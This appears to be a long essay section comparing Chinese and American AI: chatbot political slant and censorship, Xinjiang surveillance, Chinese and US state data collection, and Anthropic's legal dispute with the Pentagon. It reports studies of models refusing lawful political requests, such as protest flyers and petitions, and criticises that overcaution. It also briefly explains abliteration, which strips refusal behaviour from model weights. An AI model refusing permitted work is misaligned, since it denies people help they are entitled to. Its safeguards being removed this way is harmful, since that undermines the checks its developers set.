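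Researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Osmonbekov (2026) reports the results in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, where 50% would mean no difference. These figures measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much. Across 37 countries, the models also tended to favour a government more when answering in its country's language if that country's press was less free.

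Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the two non-Chinese models they tested, which gave slanted answers 6.4% of the time in Chinese and 1.6% in English. Developers can apparently reduce the problem. GPT-5.2 passed all ten questions about Taiwan in Ko's test in both languages, though ten questions are too few to detect a small difference.

Some American models also refuse to help people criticise certain governments. Osmonbekov describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. Working from Australia, the board tested ten models, including one from DeepSeek. They refused 34% of requests for political criticism of countries that restrict speech and 14% of those aimed at freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but made all five about Donald Trump. Llama 4 Maverick also refused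 every flyer about Xi, once on the grounds that criticism of leaders could be illegal in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast did not refuse any requests.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives the same result on a larger scale. The four American models refused 23% of requests about China, none about a foreign democracy and almost none about an invented place. Nearly all the refused requests were for help organising people. The published figures imply that these models refused about two-thirds of requests to organise opposition to the government in China. An American or Chinese chatbot could therefore have refused to help a Chinese exile in Toronto with a lawful petition.

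A user in Beijing could go to prison for following the plan, which is a reason for some caution. But that user is much better placed than the chatbot to judge the danger, and a warning would address it better than a refusal.

### Does everyone just censor different things?

A defender of Chinese AI could say that each country's models avoid whatever its own elite finds offensive. American companies do restrict their models a great deal, and users who can't get an answer may not care whether a company or a government made the decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a usable post for only 70% of the uncontroversial political facts in InfoOps Bench, partly because it kept adding advice about journalism ethics. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, and xAI admitted that a software change had steered Grok towards a particular political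 topic.

Whether a refusal comes from law or company policy might matter to a user who wants to try another chatbot. Someone whose flyer Claude refused to help with could have used Grok, because no American law required the two companies to follow the same policy. A person in Chengdu can switch from DeepSeek to Doubao, but every public chatbot in China has to meet the same political standard.

A stronger test is whether a country's models protect its own rulers. Chinese models refused 86% of requests about politics in China. American models refused none of the requests about democracies outside China, including those set in American cities such as Washington and Atlanta. Half of the requests about these democracies opposed the government, so if American models had an equivalent of Chinese political censorship, it should have appeared there. American models may still avoid subjects that these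 studies didn't test, but the two groups differ greatly on criticism and protest, which are central to free expression as defined here.

State orders and company policy are not always easy to separate. Germany makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust, and American companies operating there have to obey. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. This is much weaker than a licensing rule, because companies can turn down the contracts and sell to everyone else. But a company that depends on government business might change its public model too. In China, some censorship is the company's choice. Officials didn't necessarily ask DeepSeek to block criticism that human censors would have allowed, and Z.ai evidently found that it could be less strict in English. But these companies make their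 choices knowing that the state can shut down their products.

A model that rarely refuses requests isn't necessarily good for democracy. When Quelle and colleagues asked models to promote harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media, France's Ministral 14B complied 91% of the time and Gemini 3.6 Flash 64%, compared with 25% for Kimi K3 and 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of Kimi's refusals were political censorship, but Kimi would still have been less useful to a Russian propagandist than most of the Western models.

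### Retraining a Chinese model to answer freely

Because many Chinese models are open-weight, people outside China can modify them to remove their refusals. One method, abliteration, takes little compute. It finds the pattern of activity inside the model that accompanies refusals and removes it from the weights. A more thorough method is to train the model on good answers to the questions it used to avoid. The American search company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 and named the result R1 1776.

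These methods work better on refusals than on slant. Colville and colleagues report that "abliterated" versions of DeepSeek still gave answers that followed the Party's line. Slant can affect how a model describes religion, foreign policy or an art exhibition, while refusal is one narrow behavior. A developer also has to notice slant before trying to remove it. Some of the slant probably comes from state media in the training text, which would also explain why American models have a little of it.

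The Japanese company Abeja used government grants to build a model on Qwen2.5. When researchers asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it replied in Chinese, listed the allegations briefly and added Beijing's denials. In one answer it wrote that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's official position. It acknowledged Japan's control of some disputed islands when the question used only their Japanese name, but called them ancient Chinese territory when the question also included the Chinese name.

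A downloaded model can be more censored than the company's own website. The downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking stayed close to the Chinese government's position on Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The international website gave more balanced answers to some of the same questions because it could search the web and cite groups such as Human Rights Watch. On Xinjiang, however, the website began an answer based on foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal.

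Colville and colleagues tested products from ten companies, including foreign firms that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of Chinese information guidance. They closely read a small number of answers, so their work shows that slant can survive retraining but not how much usually does. Measuring that would require asking a model the same few hundred questions before and after retraining, and doing the same with an American model for comparison.

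The remaining slant won't matter for many uses. Abeja wants its models to work offline in factories and offices, where few people will ask about Xinjiang. The slant matters more for a school, a newspaper or a search engine, whose users may not know that the underlying model is Chinese, since the licences often don't require a company to disclose it. Retraining helps people in mainland China least, because no company could lawfully offer a retrained model to the public there.

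## How does the Chinese state use AI on its own population?

Chinese police were using facial recognition and large databases years before ChatGPT, and police don't need a chatbot with approved opinions to use AI. Anthropic's argument for an American lead relies partly on this record, especially in Xinjiang. From 2017, officials there held Uyghurs and other Muslims in political education camps, up to a million by some estimates. Officials used a computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to help choose whom to detain.

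The best technical account of the platform is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained the platform's mobile app, used by police and other officials, and hired a Berlin security company to reverse-engineer it. They read the app's code and rebuilt many of its screens. They had no password and never saw the central system, so they learned much more about the tasks officials received through the app than about how the central system selected people.

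### How the Xinjiang platform worked

Officials entered much of the data by hand. They went to people's homes or stopped them in the street and recorded their height, blood type, religion, politics, bank account and the color of their car. The platform also took data from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, devices that detect nearby phones, and petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe an identity card before filling up.

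The platform then flagged abnormal behaviour, as it defined it, mostly using simple rules. It sent an alert when someone bought petrol for a car registered to another person, a phone disappeared from the network, a household used an unusual amount of electricity or somebody stayed abroad too long. The app also listed 36 types of people for special attention, including unofficial imams and people who had gone on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, as well as people who had given up their smartphones, had too many children or seldom used their front door. It classed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

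An officer who received the petrol alert had to find out why the names didn't match and choose a reason, such as a borrowed or rented car, from a menu. The officer then recorded whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation. When someone on a watch list passed through a checkpoint, officers could get instructions from the app to collect more information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

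Someone using the name Inzhu told Human Rights Watch about a husband who often travelled back to Xinjiang from abroad. Police there found WhatsApp on his phone. He said it had come with the phone, and Inzhu sent the phone's receipt when they asked for it. They took him to a camp soon afterwards.

A leaked government bulletin shows that in one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and detained another 706 on criminal charges. The bulletin is part of the China Cables, a set of leaked documents that the UN human rights office later used as evidence, according to ICIJ's *UN reports China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang camps*.

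Little of this required advanced AI. The app used facial recognition to check people against their identity cards, but Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system did anything much more sophisticated than apply its rules. Officials had decided that using WhatsApp was a warning sign and that they could lock people up without a trial, so more accurate software would only have helped them find WhatsApp users faster.

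The UN human rights office published its own assessment in August 2022. It drew on official documents, satellite images and 40 long interviews, 26 of them with people who said they had been detained or had worked in Xinjiang's detention facilities, according to Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang*. The office found reports of torture credible and concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity", as quoted in the UN's *China responsible for serious human rights violations in Xinjiang province*. It also criticised official lists of signs of extremism, which included growing a big beard and suddenly giving up alcohol and cigarettes.

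Beijing replied that the UN assessment relied on "disinformation and lies fabricated by anti-China forces", according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*. Beijing says that the camps were vocational training centres and that its policies in Xinjiang are meant to prevent terrorism. There had been real attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi. But many, perhaps most, of the behaviours that triggered an alert had no clear connection with terrorism.

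The government says it closed the centres in 2019. Many people went to prison instead, and Xinjiang's own prosecutors reported charging about 540,000 people between 2017 and 2021. In August 2024 the UN office said that "many problematic laws and policies remain in place", according to WorldECR's *UN OHCHR on China* (2024). The app that Human Rights Watch studied dates from 2017, and little public evidence shows how the platform works now.

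### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

Xinjiang is an extreme case. The best statistical evidence about the rest of China comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that automatically extracts events from news articles. It also uses records of 28,023 purchases from facial-recognition companies by police and other public-security offices, found among almost three million government contracts.

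They found that when unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. Forces that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs.

Unrest and purchases might rise together for some other reason. A fast-growing city, for example, may have more strikes and more money for cameras. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture with itself over time, removed changes that affected the whole country in a given quarter, and controlled for economic output, population and government revenue. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest and much higher just after it, as one would expect if the police were reacting to unrest.

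The economists also used the weather to test whether unrest leads police to buy more. If protests are breaking out around the country, a thunderstorm may keep people at home in one city. The storm is unrelated to what the police there already planned to buy, so if they then buy less than police in cities that stayed dry, the likely reason is that they had no protest to deal with. The economists had an algorithm choose the combinations of 18 weather measurements and same-day unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. When they counted only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

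The method fails if weather affects police purchases in some other way, for instance if a flood reduces local government revenue. This is probably not a serious problem, because controlling for revenue did not change the result and weather on its own did not predict purchases.

It is harder to establish whether facial recognition reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather that usually brings unrest, and found that it brought less where the police already had more facial recognition. Facial recognition used by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the places with more AI were simply richer or calmer.

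This finding is less certain than the one about purchases because it depends on news reports. Police who can identify protesters may also be able to scare people out of talking to journalists, in which case the database would overstate the fall in unrest. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest.

The study also found that within two years of its first police contract from a prefecture with high recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Contracts with other government bodies in the same prefectures had a smaller effect, so the police work itself seems to have helped, perhaps because it gave companies money and large amounts of data.

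Counting products doesn't measure their importance, and Beraja and colleagues accept that most were small advances. They also don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. But their results are evidence against the hope that repression must hold back a country's AI industry, since spending on repression seems to have funded some of the industry's growth in China.

### Language models and censorship

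The data in that study end before ChatGPT's release. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, uses tenders, company documents, official announcements and job advertisements to identify newer systems. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the work. Such sources are better evidence of what agencies want and companies sell than of how well the systems work.

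The evidence is strongest for censorship. Chinese law makes websites police their own users, which has created a market for software that does it cheaply. Tencent and Baidu sell their software to smaller companies. Baidu's checks text, pictures, video and live streams and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers, whose decisions help to train it. In 100 job advertisements from 2025, employers wanted reviewers with "political acumen" and most often offered between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month ($420 to $840). Software handles most of the content, while people deal with satire, coded language and newly sensitive subjects.

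In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of about 133,000 examples, left on an unsecured server, with instructions for a language model to flag sensitive material for "public opinion work". The examples included a complaint about police officers shaking down business owners and a report on rural poverty. Many posts like these contain no forbidden words, so a language model might catch them where a keyword filter would not. It is not publicly known who built the system or whether it was used.

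The leadership wants to expand this use of AI. At a November 2025 study session, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, endorsed using AI to govern the internet, according to the European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*.

Minority languages are a gap in the system. DeepSeek and most other commercial models are poor at Uyghur and Tibetan because few customers would pay for improvements, and companies still advertise for reviewers who can read these languages. The state is therefore funding the research itself, through a laboratory set up in 2023 at Minzu University in Beijing. The laboratory is developing models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and one of its goals is a platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion. Ryan and colleagues base this on the laboratory's description of its plans, which is evidence of the state's intentions rather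 than its current abilities.

Some officials have also used American models. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and give warning when Uyghurs travelled. Another wanted promotional material for a tool that would search social media for political and religious content. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built either system. In February 2026 it reported that a user with links to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against the government's critics. The campaign was apparently real and employed hundreds of people.

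### Police, prosecutors and courts

Chinese police forces often announce new AI systems, and dozens said in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek. The evidence behind these announcements varies widely.

| System | Best public evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Following journalists and foreign students by their faces, Henan province | A 2021 tender and contract that Reuters found | Police ordered it, but Reuters could not establish whether it was running |
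| Alarms when crowds gather, Zhangjiang, Shanghai | A 2023 tender, which Baidu won | Officials asked for it |
| DeepSeek profiles of prisoners, Fujian province | A 2025 statement by the prison authority | The authority says it is building them |
| Finding wanted people on camera, Hangzhou | A police newspaper's account of an arrest within 17 minutes | It worked at least once, according to the police |
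| Risk assessments of suspects, Shanghai | Two academics who had access to the system | Prosecutors used it in real cases |

Older surveillance technology has a much clearer record than generative AI. During the protests against Covid lockdowns in 2022, police turned up at the homes of people who had covered their faces and had not spoken to an officer. Ryan and colleagues describe the use of generative AI in city surveillance as still at a fairly early stage, and expect it to help mainly by sorting large amounts of data and suggesting what officers should do next.

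The voice-recognition company iFlyTek built Shanghai's 206 System, which combines the files of the police, prosecutors and courts. It recommends whether to arrest suspects or release them on bail, using more than 50 factors that include their job, assets and credit history. The two outside academics who examined the system found that prosecutors told defendants what it had recommended, but not what data it used or how accurate it was.

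Shanghai's prosecutors have since added language models that review evidence and recommend sentences. If the model recommends prosecution and the prosecutor wants to drop the case, or it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and fill in an approval form. In both of these published examples, the prosecutor is more lenient than the model. If the check works only in that direction, it will push prosecutors towards harsher decisions.

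In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court told all courts to have AI systems by 2025, but said AI would never make the rulings. In Shenzhen, a system drafts judgments in civil and commercial cases for judges to confirm. Using AI this way is not illiberal in itself. Brazilian courts use more than 140 AI programs, and in parts of Malaysia an AI program recommends sentences to judges. Chinese defendants are worse off because they have very little chance of challenging a mistake. The Party supervises the police, prosecutors and judges, and by the prosecutors' count only 418 people were acquitted in 2024.

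### There is no single social credit score

China's "social credit" system is a set of loosely connected schemes, most of which keep records on companies, such as whether they pay their taxes or sell unsafe food. China has no national system in which AI gives every citizen a score that falls with bad behavior, though many Western accounts describe one.

The part of China's social credit system that affects individuals most is a court blacklist of people who have failed to obey a judgment, usually by not paying a debt. They can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities have also tried giving residents points. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, everyone started with 1,000 and could earn more by volunteering or lose some for a traffic offence. These local schemes never became a national one. Sesame Credit, which foreigners often mistake for a government score, is a commercial product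 from Ant Group.

The social credit system uses very little AI, since it consists mainly of agencies sharing lists. It can still do harm. A court blacklisted the investigative journalist Liu Hu, who had lost a defamation case, after deciding that the apology it had ordered was inadequate. But the AI used in political repression is found in police systems, which are separate and much more dangerous.

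### What holds the machinery back

Chinese surveillance is less unified than its planners would like. The Xinjiang app let officers explain a person's disappearance by recording that the person had left the region. If the platform had been connected to police databases elsewhere in China, it would presumably have had that information already. Ryan and colleagues think combining data from different departments and places is at least as hard as collecting it. Chinese officials hope AI will solve much of this problem.

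Money is another limit. Xinjiang's spending on domestic security nearly doubled in 2017, to about 58 billion yuan. Local governments elsewhere buy many of their own systems, and a lot of these governments have been short of money since the property market collapsed.

The work also takes many people. Xinjiang's authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and one official complained that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. The app also monitored these officials by scoring their work.

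Predicting what people will do is still difficult. In November 2024 a man drove into a crowd in Zhuhai and killed 35 people, apparently out of anger over a divorce settlement. Local governments responded with methods similar to those of the 1960s, sending neighbourhood workers to look for people with failed investments, broken marriages and other grievances.

Such a system can do harm even when it is inaccurate. Early versions of the Xinjiang platform wrongly labelled some people as high risk, and the police had orders to follow it anyway. A wrong prediction does less damage where people can get a lawyer and a hearing.

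### A privacy law mainly for companies

China has had a strict privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law, since November 2021. A company needs consent or another legal reason to use people's data, and regulators can fine it up to 5% of its annual turnover. In July 2022 they fined the taxi app DiDi 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, partly for collecting passengers' facial data. Individuals could sometimes win privacy cases even before the law existed. Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a Hangzhou wildlife park that wanted to scan visitors' faces, and the courts ordered the park to delete Guo's data.

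The law also covers state agencies, but far more loosely. They must stay within their legal powers and tell people what they collect, unless doing so would interfere with their work. The law allows cameras in public places for public security. If an agency breaks these rules, its superiors order it to correct the problem, and individual officials may be disciplined, but the agency faces no fine like DiDi's.

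In the same summer as that fine, a hacker offered to sell what appeared to be Shanghai police records on as many as a billion people. Censors blocked discussion of the leak, and no police agency is known to have been publicly penalized for it.

Stricter legal wording alone would not change much. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2019 that many, and perhaps all, of the surveillance practices in Xinjiang already appeared to violate Chinese law. The police continued them because they answer only to the Party.

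### What do Chinese people think?

Surveys suggest that Chinese people mind surveillance less than Westerners do. In an online survey published in 2021, Genia Kostka and colleagues found that 67% of Chinese respondents accepted facial recognition, compared with 50% in Britain, 48% in the United States and 38% in Germany. In an earlier survey by Kostka, about 80% of Chinese respondents approved of social credit. If these answers are sincere, many of the people whose privacy is at stake would not object, which complicates the liberal case against surveillance.

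It is hard to know how sincere Chinese survey respondents are, because someone who fears surveillance has a good reason not to tell a stranger. Researchers can get around this with a list experiment, in which they show people several statements and ask only how many they agree with, not which ones. Half the respondents get one extra, sensitive statement, so the difference between the two groups' average counts shows what share of people agree with it. When Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues did this in China, support for the CCP was between 50% and 70%, compared with about 90% when they asked directly.

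If Chinese respondents exaggerated their support for facial recognition as much, their real support would be no higher than Americans'. They may exaggerate less, since a question about cameras is less dangerous than one about the Party, and some people do feel safer with cameras around. But approval also depends on what people have heard. When Kostka and two other researchers told Chinese students that the state could use social credit for repression, the students' support for it fell. Chinese state media rarely mention that use, so even people who sincerely favor surveillance may have heard only about its benefits.

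## Does the United States limit state use of AI more effectively?

American agencies also use AI and large databases to watch people inside the United States, and one of their immigration tools works rather like the Xinjiang platform. But Chinese police answer only to the Party, while American agencies also face courts, a legislature and a press that the president does not control. Whether the United States limits state use of AI more effectively depends on how often these institutions stop an agency from using it.

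### What American agencies collect

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, intelligence agencies can, without a warrant, order American phone and internet companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies also get messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners, according to *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), a briefing by the privacy group EPIC. The FBI can then search the collection for an American's name, again without a warrant. In a 2022 opinion, later declassified, the secret court that oversees the program described improper FBI searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court still approved the program for another year.

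Agencies can also buy data. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar records, which they get from phone apps, and agencies have bought them without a warrant. According to a report for the director of national intelligence, released in 2023, the information on sale covers nearly everyone. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

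The US government's use of AI is most visible in immigration enforcement. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software from the data company Palantir to find migrants. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps it choose whom to deport. The news site 404 Media later described another Palantir tool that puts possible targets on a map, opens a file on each one and scores how likely the person is to live at a given address. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department. ICE officers can also photograph people in the street and look up their faces in government databases. People can't decline the scan, according to an internal document that 404 Media obtained, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, even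 those of citizens.

Like the Xinjiang platform, the mapping tool combines separate databases and is used to send officers to people's homes. Its stated purpose is to find people who may be in the country illegally, whereas the Xinjiang platform flagged people for using WhatsApp. But the American government has also targeted immigrants for their opinions. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to find foreign students whose social media posts appeared to support Hamas and cancel their visas. That month agents arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article in a student newspaper criticising Tufts University's response to the war in Gaza. It is not publicly known whether AI played any part in her arrest. A judge ordered her release after six weeks, and that September another judge ruled that deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian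 speech violated the First Amendment.

### Five checks on the state

| Check | An American case where it worked | An American case where it failed | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | In 2025 a judge stopped the health department from giving 20 states' Medicaid records to immigration officers, though he later allowed basic details such as addresses | In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that agencies had collected their messages | People have won privacy cases against companies, but there is no known case of a court ending a police surveillance program |
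| Legislature | In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records | In 2026 the House refused to extend Section 702, but collection continued | The full National People's Congress has never voted down a government bill |
| Elections | In 2020 Michigan voters required police to get a warrant for electronic data | Barack Obama campaigned against warrantless wiretapping, then kept the bulk collection of phone records as president | Voters can't remove national leaders |
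| Press | In 2013 newspapers published Edward Snowden's documents about that collection | *The New York Times* held back a story on warrantless wiretapping for over a year, until after the 2004 election | State television has exposed shops that secretly scanned customers' faces, but censors suppress stories about the police |
| Companies | In 2020 Amazon stopped letting police use its facial recognition | In 2008 Yahoo refused a surveillance order and lost in the secret court | No AI developer has publicly refused work for the police or army, as far as is known |

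Secrecy contributed to several of the American failures. The plaintiffs in 2013 included lawyers and journalists with good reason to think that agencies were reading their messages, but they couldn't prove it because the list of targets was secret. Voters in 2004 could not punish President Bush for wiretapping they hadn't heard of. After Snowden's documents came out, other checks began to work. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the collection of phone records went beyond the law, and the next month Congress ended the program, which had run for more than a decade.

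Even an open defeat for the government can take a long time to have any effect. On June 11, 2026, the House voted 218 to 198 against extending Section 702. *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that 19 Republicans opposed the extension, including Thomas Massie, who demanded a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. The law lapsed the next day. But the secret court had approved further collection in March, and that approval remains valid until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants tighter limits. When Yahoo refused to hand over data during a similar lapse in 2008, the court ordered it to comply. Companies that refuse now risk fines of $250,000 a day, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

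Judges also disagree about whether searching the collection for information about an American can require a warrant. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a federal appeals court in 2019 and a New York judge in December 2024 supported the argument that it can. The secret court that approves the program has rejected that argument.

A company's refusal often has little effect on the state. When Amazon stopped working with the police on facial recognition, the police could still buy the technology from firms such as Clearview AI.

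The Chinese government sometimes gives way to public anger. In September 2020 the city of Suzhou introduced an app that scored residents on their civility, then withdrew it within days after an outcry online. But residents had no court or election through which to force the city to withdraw it, so they had to rely on officials choosing to listen.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest test of whether an American AI company can refuse the state's demands. The most detailed account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while those terms were in place.

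In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted assurances on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

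On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

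Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On March 3 he made the supply-chain designation formal, the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The next morning the official leading the talks emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

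Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on March 26. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the other designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon got AI during an active war.

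Lin issued her full ruling on August 27. The government's written case was a four-page memo that officials finished only after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. In it, they warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government largely dropped the point. Lin ruled that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, denied it a fair process and misused the supply-chain law. She left the Pentagon free to end its contracts and choose another supplier.

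On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 under the second law, which dates from 2018. The law Lin considered covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their reasoning that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but noted that it shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon would need new versions. They also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

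Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for saboteurs and that a company openly enforcing its contract was not one. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

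Both rulings now stand. The 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order for military contractors to avoid Anthropic. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and by mid-November they had not decided whether to. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

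### What the dispute shows

The case shows that an American company can sue the government and partly win, but also that the government can punish a refusal. Lin's temporary order in March stopped measures that the president had personally announced, and the agencies obeyed it for more than five months. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using its Mythos model. The lawsuit also made officials' emails public, including the one about being close to a deal. Jack Ma, by contrast, did not sue when Chinese regulators halted Ant Group's share sale.

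But the Pentagon has kept Anthropic out under the 2018 law since March. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It could afford to fight two lawsuits at once, but a start-up dependent on one military contract probably could not.

The refusal also did little to limit what the Pentagon can do with AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. That depends on surveillance law, so "all lawful uses" could include searching Section 702 data or analysing location records bought from a broker.

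### Are the two records alike in kind?

One could conclude that the United States and China differ only in degree. Both governments collect huge amounts of data with help from private companies, and both have punished a company after a dispute with its leader. The United States has also used AI in a widely condemned war on Iran. A defender of the American system can't blame all of this on Trump, because Section 702 began under Bush, and Obama, Trump and Biden all signed renewals.

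Some of this power also reaches critics abroad. In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert who had accused Israel of genocide. American sanctions can make it hard to use a bank almost anywhere. A government with capable AI could search for thousands of people with similar views and prepare the paperwork to sanction each of them. There is no public evidence that the United States plans to do this, but it already uses the legal power to impose such sanctions.

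The best reply is that the amount of surveillance matters less than whether anyone can stop it when a country's leaders want to continue. In the United States, people sometimes can. Judges freed Öztürk and blocked Trump's order against Anthropic without needing the president's permission. Voters can replace the president, and a new one could withdraw the remaining designation on the first day in office. Chinese citizens can complain, and officials may listen, but nobody outside the Party can overrule its leaders.

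This is a difference in kind, because it affects whether a bad policy can be corrected without the consent of the people who made it. It would matter even if American agencies collected as much data as Chinese ones. But it protects some people much better than others. A citizen has a vote and strong constitutional rights. A migrant facing deportation usually goes before an immigration judge who works for the Justice Department, part of the same government that wants the deportation. Foreigners abroad, like Tomás B., can't vote, and Section 702 exists to collect the messages of people like them. The two governments are much more alike for these foreigners, though they may still benefit when Americans restrain the U.S. government.

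### Could AI weaken the American checks?

Many of the checks depend on people inside the government. In March 2004 senior officials at the Justice Department and the FBI prepared to resign over part of the warrantless wiretapping program, and Bush changed it. Snowden was able to leak secret files because he had access to them as a contractor. If AI reads more of the messages and chooses more of the targets, fewer people will know what an agency is doing and be able to resign or go to a newspaper. Amodei has the same worry about drone armies.

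Cost has also limited surveillance. An agency can buy a whole city's location records today, but it doesn't have enough analysts to study everyone in them. A language model could combine a person's movements, purchases and public posts into a summary for a few cents. Each step might be legal, because Congress and the courts have regulated how agencies get data more than what they can infer from it. Amodei has called for new laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

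A developer could train its model to refuse illegal orders, as the officials in 2004 were ready to do. The September ruling makes that riskier. The majority treated Anthropic's influence over Claude's behaviour as a reason to exclude the company, so a developer whose model refused some orders could be excluded on the same grounds. A president who wanted an obedient system could also turn to other suppliers.

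AI may also help people who hold the state to account. Journalists can use it to search leaked files, and defence lawyers can use it to check thousands of pages of evidence. AI systems can also keep a complete record of what officials asked them to do, which would be very useful to a judge. But outsiders need access to the files and records for any of this to work, and secrecy has been the main obstacle for decades.

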